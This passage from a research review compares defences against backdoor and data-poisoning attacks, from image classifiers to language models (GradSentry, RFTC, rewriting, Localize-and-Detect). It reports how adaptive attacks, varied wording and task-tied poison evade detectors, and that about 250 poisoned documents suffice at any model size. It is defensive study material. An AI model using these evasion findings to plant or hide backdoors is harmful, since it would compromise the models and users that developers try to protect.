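The results conflict sharply, however, for attacks designed to evade detectors that use activations. Each figure below is the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images that the detector caught.

| Detector and attack | Qi and colleagues | Lin and colleagues, balanced data |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, Adap-Patch | 0% | 91.7% |
| Activation clustering, Adap-Blend | 0% | 88.0% |
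| Spectral signatures, Adap-Patch | 1.1% | 85.9% |
| Spectral signatures, Adap-Blend | 51.6% | 83.6% |
| Confusion training, Adap-Patch | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| Confusion training, Adap-Blend | 96.2% | 86.7% |

Differences in tuning are unlikely to explain the gap between 0% and more than 85%, so the attacks probably differed. Both attacks would be easier to detect, for example, if fewer correctly labelled images carried the trigger. Lin and colleagues also required an ASR above 90%, and may have needed a more conspicuous version of the attack to reach it. Two papers can therefore test a detector against attacks of the same name but on quite different data.

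The studies disagree about Blend partly because they measure different things. On balanced CIFAR-10 data, 11 of the 12 existing defences that Lin and colleagues tested detected more than 80% of the Blend poison, which suggests the attack is easy to catch. Wu and colleagues judged defences by the final model and found Blend hard to stop. Both findings can be right, because in GTSRB tests by Qi and colleagues, a few Blend images left in the training data were enough to implant the backdoor.

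Incompatibility clustering has the most mixed record of the filters. It did well in its designers' tests and in most of those by Khaddaj and colleagues. But on CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues found that BadNets, the simplest attack in their study, still had an average ASR of 93.8% after the filter was used. Datasets with many classes and high poisoning rates explain much of the difference, as described above. However, even at a rate of 0.5%, where the poisoned images are still a minority, the average ASR over all attacks was 55.9%. Default settings chosen for datasets with 10 or 43 classes may also have contributed.

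Studies disagree about whether networks learn poisoned examples faster than clean ones, as anti-backdoor learning assumes. In contrast to the original experiments with that method, Wu and colleagues found some BadNets runs in which the loss fell more slowly on poisoned examples, although the backdoor eventually worked. They suspect that the small trigger patch does not reliably survive the random changes made to images during training. If so, an ordinary training setting can reverse the difference in learning speed that the defence relies on.

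## Does the pipeline work for language models?

The large comparisons all tested image classifiers. Filtering can also work for language models, but researchers have shown this mainly on small fine-tuning datasets. The newer detectors also omit much of the original pipeline. They don't group examples by label, and two of those described below never train a first model on the untrusted data.

### What changes at each stage

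A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and training raises the probability of the token that comes next in the training text. Developers first *pretrain* the model on a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. They then *fine-tune* it on a much smaller set of prompts and responses.

Training the first model adds the most computation. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as running the model on it. A defender who pretrained one model, ran all the data through it to record activations and then pretrained another would need about two and a third times the computation of a single pretraining run. Fine-tuning on a few thousand examples can take minutes, so it is much easier to repeat.

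The second difficulty is how to group the examples. Activation clustering compares examples that share a label, but a translation or an answer to a question has no label. Treating each token as a class doesn't help, because there are tens of thousands of tokens and a single response contains many. The defender can instead cluster the whole dataset, which makes the poison a smaller share of the group, or score each example separately.

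A language model also produces activations for every token at every layer, so a 500-token response from a model with 32 layers gives 16,000 vectors. Averaging them could hide a short malicious phrase, while using only the last one assumes that it still contains a trace of the backdoor.

Text classifiers avoid some of these problems because they have labels. In 2022, Cui and colleagues introduced CUBE, a detector for such classifiers, together with the OpenBackdoor benchmark. According to *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), CUBE trains a small text model and then clusters its activations with HDBSCAN, the algorithm that FLARE later used for images.

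An earlier test had shown that poisoned text can be hard to find by looking for unusual examples. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020) ranked training examples by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Reading the 622 examples with the highest perplexity, about 9% of the data, would have found only 18 of the 50 poisoned ones. Ranking examples by how close their activations were to those of inputs with the trigger worked better, but finding 42 of the poisoned examples still meant reading 1,555 examples. A real defender would also need to know the trigger to compute this ranking.

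### GradSentry: one score per example

GradSentry scores each fine-tuning example by the gradient of its loss, which training uses to adjust the model's parameters.

1. Take the model as it is before fine-tuning.
2. For each example, compute the gradient for the output matrix $W$, which converts the last hidden activations into a score for every token. To save time, keep only the first eighth of its rows and columns.
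3. Find the 16 largest singular values of this gradient, $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{16}$. They measure its strength in its 16 main directions.
4. Divide each by their sum to get shares $p_j=\sigma_j/\sum_l\sigma_l$, and compute the normalised entropy
$$\bar H=-\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}p_j\log p_j .$$
5. Plot the scores of all examples as a smooth curve and set the threshold at the lowest point between the peak nearest 0 and the peak nearest 1. If there are no two clear peaks, use 0.7.
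6. Remove every example above the threshold and fine-tune the model on the rest.

The entropy is 0 if the gradient has a single direction and 1 if all 16 are equally strong. With four directions instead of 16, shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give an entropy of 0.12, while 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% give 0.92. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to have higher entropy because the model must learn both the ordinary task and the link between the trigger and the malicious response from them.

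They tested this on Llama-2-7B with four datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 question-answer pairs each. The trigger was a rare token, a fixed sentence, a combination of words in different parts of the prompt, or a biblical writing style. In every attack, the malicious response invited the user to click on a link. With 10% of the data poisoned, the undefended models had attack success rates between 50% and 99.5%.

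GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack, and the attack success rate fell to zero. On three datasets it removed almost no clean examples. On the fourth, WebQA, Zhao and colleagues report an F1 score of about 71%, which implies that it discarded roughly 9% of the clean data. GradSentry took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example. It also caught all the poison when they fine-tuned every parameter instead of a small added set, and it did so on average at every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%.

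The two clustering methods in the comparison, CUBE and GraCeFul, did much worse when most of the data was poisoned. GraCeFul fails in that case because it clusters gradients of the same output matrix and removes the smaller cluster. Both methods also removed many examples from datasets with no poison, as the table shows.

| Clean dataset | Removed by CUBE | Removed by GraCeFul | Removed by GradSentry |
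|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 20.6% | 47.5% | 10.6% |
| FreebaseQA | 33.8% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| CoQA | 43.2% | 22.4% | 0.1% |
| NQ | 8.8% | 8.3% | 0.6% |

### Poison or just a longer answer?

There is a simpler possible explanation for GradSentry's success. The gradient for the output matrix is a sum with one term per token,

$$G=\sum_{k}(q_k-u_k)\,a_k^{\top},$$

where $a_k$ is the last hidden activation vector at position $k$, $q_k$ lists the predicted probabilities of all tokens, and $u_k$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. Each term adds at most one direction. If the loss counts only the tokens of the answer, as is common in fine-tuning, an answer of $m$ tokens has at most $m$ non-zero singular values, and its score cannot exceed $\log m/\log 16$. That limit is 0.5 for four tokens and 0.75 for eight.

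On FreebaseQA, CoQA and NQ, the best thresholds for Llama-2-7B were all close to 0.75. Most answers to such questions are a few words long, and every attack lengthened them by adding the same invitation to click. GradSentry may therefore have separated short answers from long ones. A backdoor that replaced one short answer with another, such as "Paris" with "Rome", would stay below the threshold no matter how much it harmed the model.

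Zhao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the method. This attacker added ordinary sentences to the prompt and kept more of the correct answer before the malicious text, but GradSentry still caught all the poisoned examples. If GradSentry relies on length, this result is expected, because the malicious text still made the answers longer. A test on clean and poisoned responses of equal length would show whether it does.

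GradSentry's results also depend on the choice of layer. When it was applied to several layers in the middle of the network, the automatic threshold flagged essentially the whole dataset. The best threshold also varied between models, from about 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B to 0.80 for Vicuna-7B, so a fixed value would be unreliable.

### Looking for answers that resemble each other

If poisoned responses share a phrase, a defender may be able to find them without using the model's activations or gradients. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called RFTC. RFTC requires a small reference model that can already do the task, such as a translation model with 78 million parameters.

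1. Give each prompt to the reference model and record its response.
2. Split the response in the dataset into sentences, and count what share of each sentence's adjacent word pairs also occur in the reference response.
3. Mark the example as suspicious if this share is below 10% for any sentence.
4. Convert the suspicious responses into TF-IDF vectors, which count the words in a text and give more weight to words that are rare in the other texts.
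5. Cluster these vectors with $k$-means, the general form of the 2-means algorithm, using at most ten clusters.
6. Keep the cluster whose members lie furthest from their centre on average, and remove the others.

If a translation ends with the unrelated sentence "Get out of my way!", the example looks suspicious because nothing in the reference translation matches that sentence. An unusual but correct translation may also look suspicious, but it shares few words with other suspicious examples. The poisoned responses all contain the same sentence, so they form a tight cluster.

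Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested RFTC on two Chinese–English translation datasets and CoQA, with poisoning rates of 1% to 5%. In the main tests, it caught 95.9% to 99.8% of the poisoned examples and removed almost no clean ones. When Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned on the remaining data, the attack success rate (ASR) was zero, compared with 80% to 99% without a defence.

The method needs both its steps, comparison with the reference model and then clustering. In most tests, the comparison marked 11% to 15% of the clean examples as suspicious. Clustering without the comparison wrongly removed 23% to 44% of the clean examples at a poisoning rate of 1%, and clustering the full translation dataset this way needed more than the available 256 gigabytes of memory.

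RFTC also failed clearly in one case, catching only 65.4% of the poison when 1% of 10,000 examples were poisoned and the triggers were rare words. The attacks used three different malicious sentences, so the method probably put one of the three groups in the clean cluster. The clustering step alone also left about one or two thirds of the poison behind in several of its failures.

RFTC removed 9.4% of CoQA and 4.7% of one translation dataset when there was no poison, because step 6 treats every cluster but one as malicious. Poisoned responses can fill those clusters during an attack, but otherwise the clusters contain clean responses that happen to be similar.

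The results for GraCeFul differ sharply between the two studies. On CoQA, Zhao and colleagues found it caught at least 99% of the poison with hardly any false positives. Chen, Zhang and colleagues found it removed 17% to 21% of the clean data and caught only two thirds of the poison in one attack. The poisoning rate may explain much of the difference. When Zhao and colleagues tested GraCeFul on CoQA without any poison, it removed 22% of the data, so at low poisoning rates it may be removing a natural group of clean examples.

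RFTC depends on poisoned responses sharing words, and on a reference model giving roughly the same answer as the dataset. Translation meets the second condition fairly well, but a request for a poem or advice has many good answers, so most clean responses would look suspicious.

### Poison that looks like ordinary data

Some poisoned examples contain neither an odd phrase nor a wrong answer. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, Furukawa and Oprea (2026) mixed 100 such examples with 5,040 clean ones from a set of mathematics problems. They tested three anomaly detectors on the prompts, the responses and both together, and also asked a language model to judge the quality of each example. The anomaly detectors' cut-off was 2%, about the true share of poisoned examples.

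Five of the ten configurations found no poisoned examples. The best, the CVDD detector applied to the responses, found 38.8% of the poisoned examples, and 36.9% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. Another detector, applied to the prompts, found 40%, but only 2% of the examples it flagged were poisoned, which is about as good as choosing at random. The language model used as a judge found 4.1%.

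The test shows that removing strange or low-quality examples is not enough. RFTC would also have had little to detect, because it looks for responses that disagree with a reference model and repeat one another. The detectors tested examine only the text, so the test doesn't show how GradSentry or a detector based on activations would have done.

### Why 250 documents are hard to find

The main difficulty with pretraining data is that an attacker needs so little poison. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Their backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. It worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100.

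The poisoned documents had 1,680 tokens on average, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens, which gives

$$\frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.00016\%,$$

or about one token in 620,000. For the smallest model, which trained on about 12 billion tokens, the share was 0.0035%. The larger model needed no more poison even though it saw over 20 times as much clean text.

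This is a problem for any detector that needs the poison to make up a minimum share of the data. The separation lemma for spectral signatures requires the clean and poisoned means to be about 410 standard deviations apart for the smallest model and 1,900 for the largest. The lemma's condition is stricter than necessary in practice, but the same 250 documents still become harder to find as developers add clean data, and they remain just as effective.

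Scoring each document separately avoids part of this problem, but the defender still needs a threshold. GradSentry looks for two peaks in the distribution of scores, but 250 documents among more than a hundred million would not produce a visible peak. It would then have to use its fixed threshold of 0.7, which Zhao and colleagues chose for short questions and answers.

False positives matter less in pretraining because a developer can usually discard 1% of a web collection, so the filter's threshold can be strict. If 100 surviving poisoned documents are harmless, a filter only has to catch 60% of 250. But an attacker who can publish 250 documents can perhaps publish 2,500, which would still be only 0.0016% of the largest model's data, and the filter would then have to catch 96% of them.

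The finding also suggests that the first model could be smaller. If a small model learns the backdoor from the same number of documents as a large one, a defender could train a model with 600 million parameters on all 260 billion tokens and inspect that, using about 5% of the computation needed for the 13-billion-parameter model. This would only help if the small model also learns the backdoor with that much clean data, and if a detector can find the backdoor's trace without labels.

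Fine-tuning follows the same pattern. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed. So poison can be almost as hard to find in a large fine-tuning set as in a pretraining set, and the poisoning rates of 1% to 10% used in most detector tests may be far higher than an attacker needs.

Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more complicated one might need more examples. The researchers also didn't test whether the backdoor survives the safety training that developers apply before release. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made the model switch languages weakened slowly during further pretraining on clean text.

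### Rewriting examples instead of removing them

A defender who can't tell which examples are poisoned can rewrite all of them, hoping to keep the useful content and remove the trigger, the malicious response or both. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) use an eight-billion-parameter language model to do this. For each training example, their method finds similar examples in a trusted collection, then gives them to the rewriting model along with the untrusted example and an instruction to produce a safe version. The defender then fine-tunes on the rewritten dataset.

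They tested five attacks from the BackdoorLLM benchmark on four models with one to eight billion parameters. The table gives the ASR averaged over all attacks and models, and the total time for one attack on the largest model, including fine-tuning and the test responses. CROW changes the fine-tuning to make the model's layers behave more consistently. CleanGen replaces suspicious tokens while the finished model generates text, and quantisation stores the model's parameters less precisely.

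| Defence | When it acts | Average ASR | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6% | 4.7 min |
| Rewriting with trusted examples | before training | 30.7% | 6.5 min |
| Rewriting without them | before training | 40.2% | 5.3 min |
| Paraphrasing | before training | 41.0% | 6.4 min |
| CROW | during training | 68.6% | 9.2 min |
| CleanGen | while writing | 49.0% | 33.7 min |
| Quantisation | after training | 71.5% | 4.7 min |

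Rewriting with trusted examples gave the lowest average attack success rate, 31%, but a backdoor that works that often is still dangerous. On Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 44.6%. Halloran and Bhatt also offer a proof that trusted examples make a safe rewrite more likely, but it compares two ways of rewriting and does not put a limit on how much poison is left.

The method also helped against poison without a trigger. Mixing 2% harmful examples into a dataset of 5,000 raised the share of harmful requests that Llama-3.1-8B complied with from 2.1% to 72.0%, and rewriting reduced it to 33.4%. Rewriting a clean fine-tuning dataset did no visible damage, changing the average score on seven standard tests by at most 1.5 percentage points.

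Rewriting only the prompt is a much weaker defence. Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested translating each prompt into another language and back. The attack still succeeded 58% to 99% of the time, because the malicious responses stayed in the dataset. In one case, translation removed 98.7% of the triggers, but the backdoor still worked 72% of the time.

The choice between rewriting and removal depends on whether the detector finds the poison. When GradSentry or RFTC detected it, removal reduced the ASR to zero, while rewriting on average did not. But rewriting needs no threshold or estimate of the poisoning rate, so it could be useful where filters find little of the poison. It also changes every clean example, and the rewriting model must be trustworthy.

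### When only the finished model is available

Someone who downloads only a fine-tuned model may still have the *base model*, the version before fine-tuning, and can compare the two. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses this comparison to look for poison tied to a task instead of a trigger. For example, the model might mention a certain country whenever it writes verse.

The first stage searches for the affected task among 141 candidates, with up to 30 prompts each. The base model continues every prompt by up to 64 tokens. Both models then read the same text, and the method compares the probabilities $p$ and $q$ that they give to the next token at each position. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

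$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q).$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is zero if the two models agree exactly. The method averages $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ for each task and passes the three tasks with the highest averages to the second stage.

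A large difference can also come from harmless fine-tuning, so the second stage compares the models' responses. It collects 90 responses per task from each model and searches for strings of one to six words that occur in the fine-tuned model's responses but never in the base model's. If such a string contains a new word and appears in at least 60% of the responses, the method reports the fine-tuned model as poisoned.

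Sun and colleagues tested 216 poisoned models, half based on Llama-3.1-8B and half on Qwen2.5-7B. Each had trained on 1,000 clean examples and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned ones, so 1.0% to 4.8% of the data was poisoned. The table shows how many of the Llama models passed each stage. The last column includes only attacks with an ASR of at least 60%.

| Result | All 108 models | 53 successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
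| Affected task among the top three | 73 | 49 |
| Malicious content found when the task is known | 64 | 49 |
| Complete method reports the right task | 56 | 45 |

For Qwen, the complete method reported the right task for 61 of the 108 models. It flagged one of 30 clean models, because "make sure" occurred unusually often in that model's dialogue summaries. Detection and attack success match partly by definition, since both count responses that contain the malicious text and use a threshold of 60%.

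The method needs a list of tasks that includes the affected one. When Sun and colleagues removed the affected task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned Llama models as clean. An attacker can also vary the wording. One attack that rotated between five names for the same thing kept its ASR above 60%, although no single name reached the threshold.

Access to the model's activations didn't help. When Sun and colleagues compared the last layer's hidden activations in the two models, the affected task ranked in the top three for only 25 of the 108 Llama models. When they compared attention outputs, it did so for 29. Attention outputs identified the task in all 108 when they also used models fine-tuned on clean data as a reference. But in three tests with matching clean models, the task ranked first by this measure whether or not the training examples were poisoned, so the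 measure had detected the fine-tuning, not the poison. A related method that used the model's internal states to identify which responses contained the malicious content also failed, with an AUROC of 0.519, where 0.5 is chance.

Other scanners try to recover a trigger from text that the model has memorised. Sun and colleagues tested one of these scanners, by Bullwinkel and colleagues. It detected two of four models with an ordinary trigger, but none of 18 models with poison tied to a task, which have no trigger to recover.

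Users can also leave the backdoor in place and try to suppress it while the model writes, but test results conflict. One such method, CleanGen, left an average ASR of 49% in tests by Halloran and Bhatt, but at most 0.3% in tests by Zhao and colleagues. In the latter tests, it also roughly halved accuracy on FreebaseQA, from about 62% to between 31% and 34% for three attacks, and did even worse on the fourth.

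Fine-tuning on carefully filtered data does not make a downloaded model safe if someone has already planted a backdoor in it. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) paired attacks and defences from before, during and after fine-tuning, and found that a defence designed for one phase rarely worked against attacks from another.
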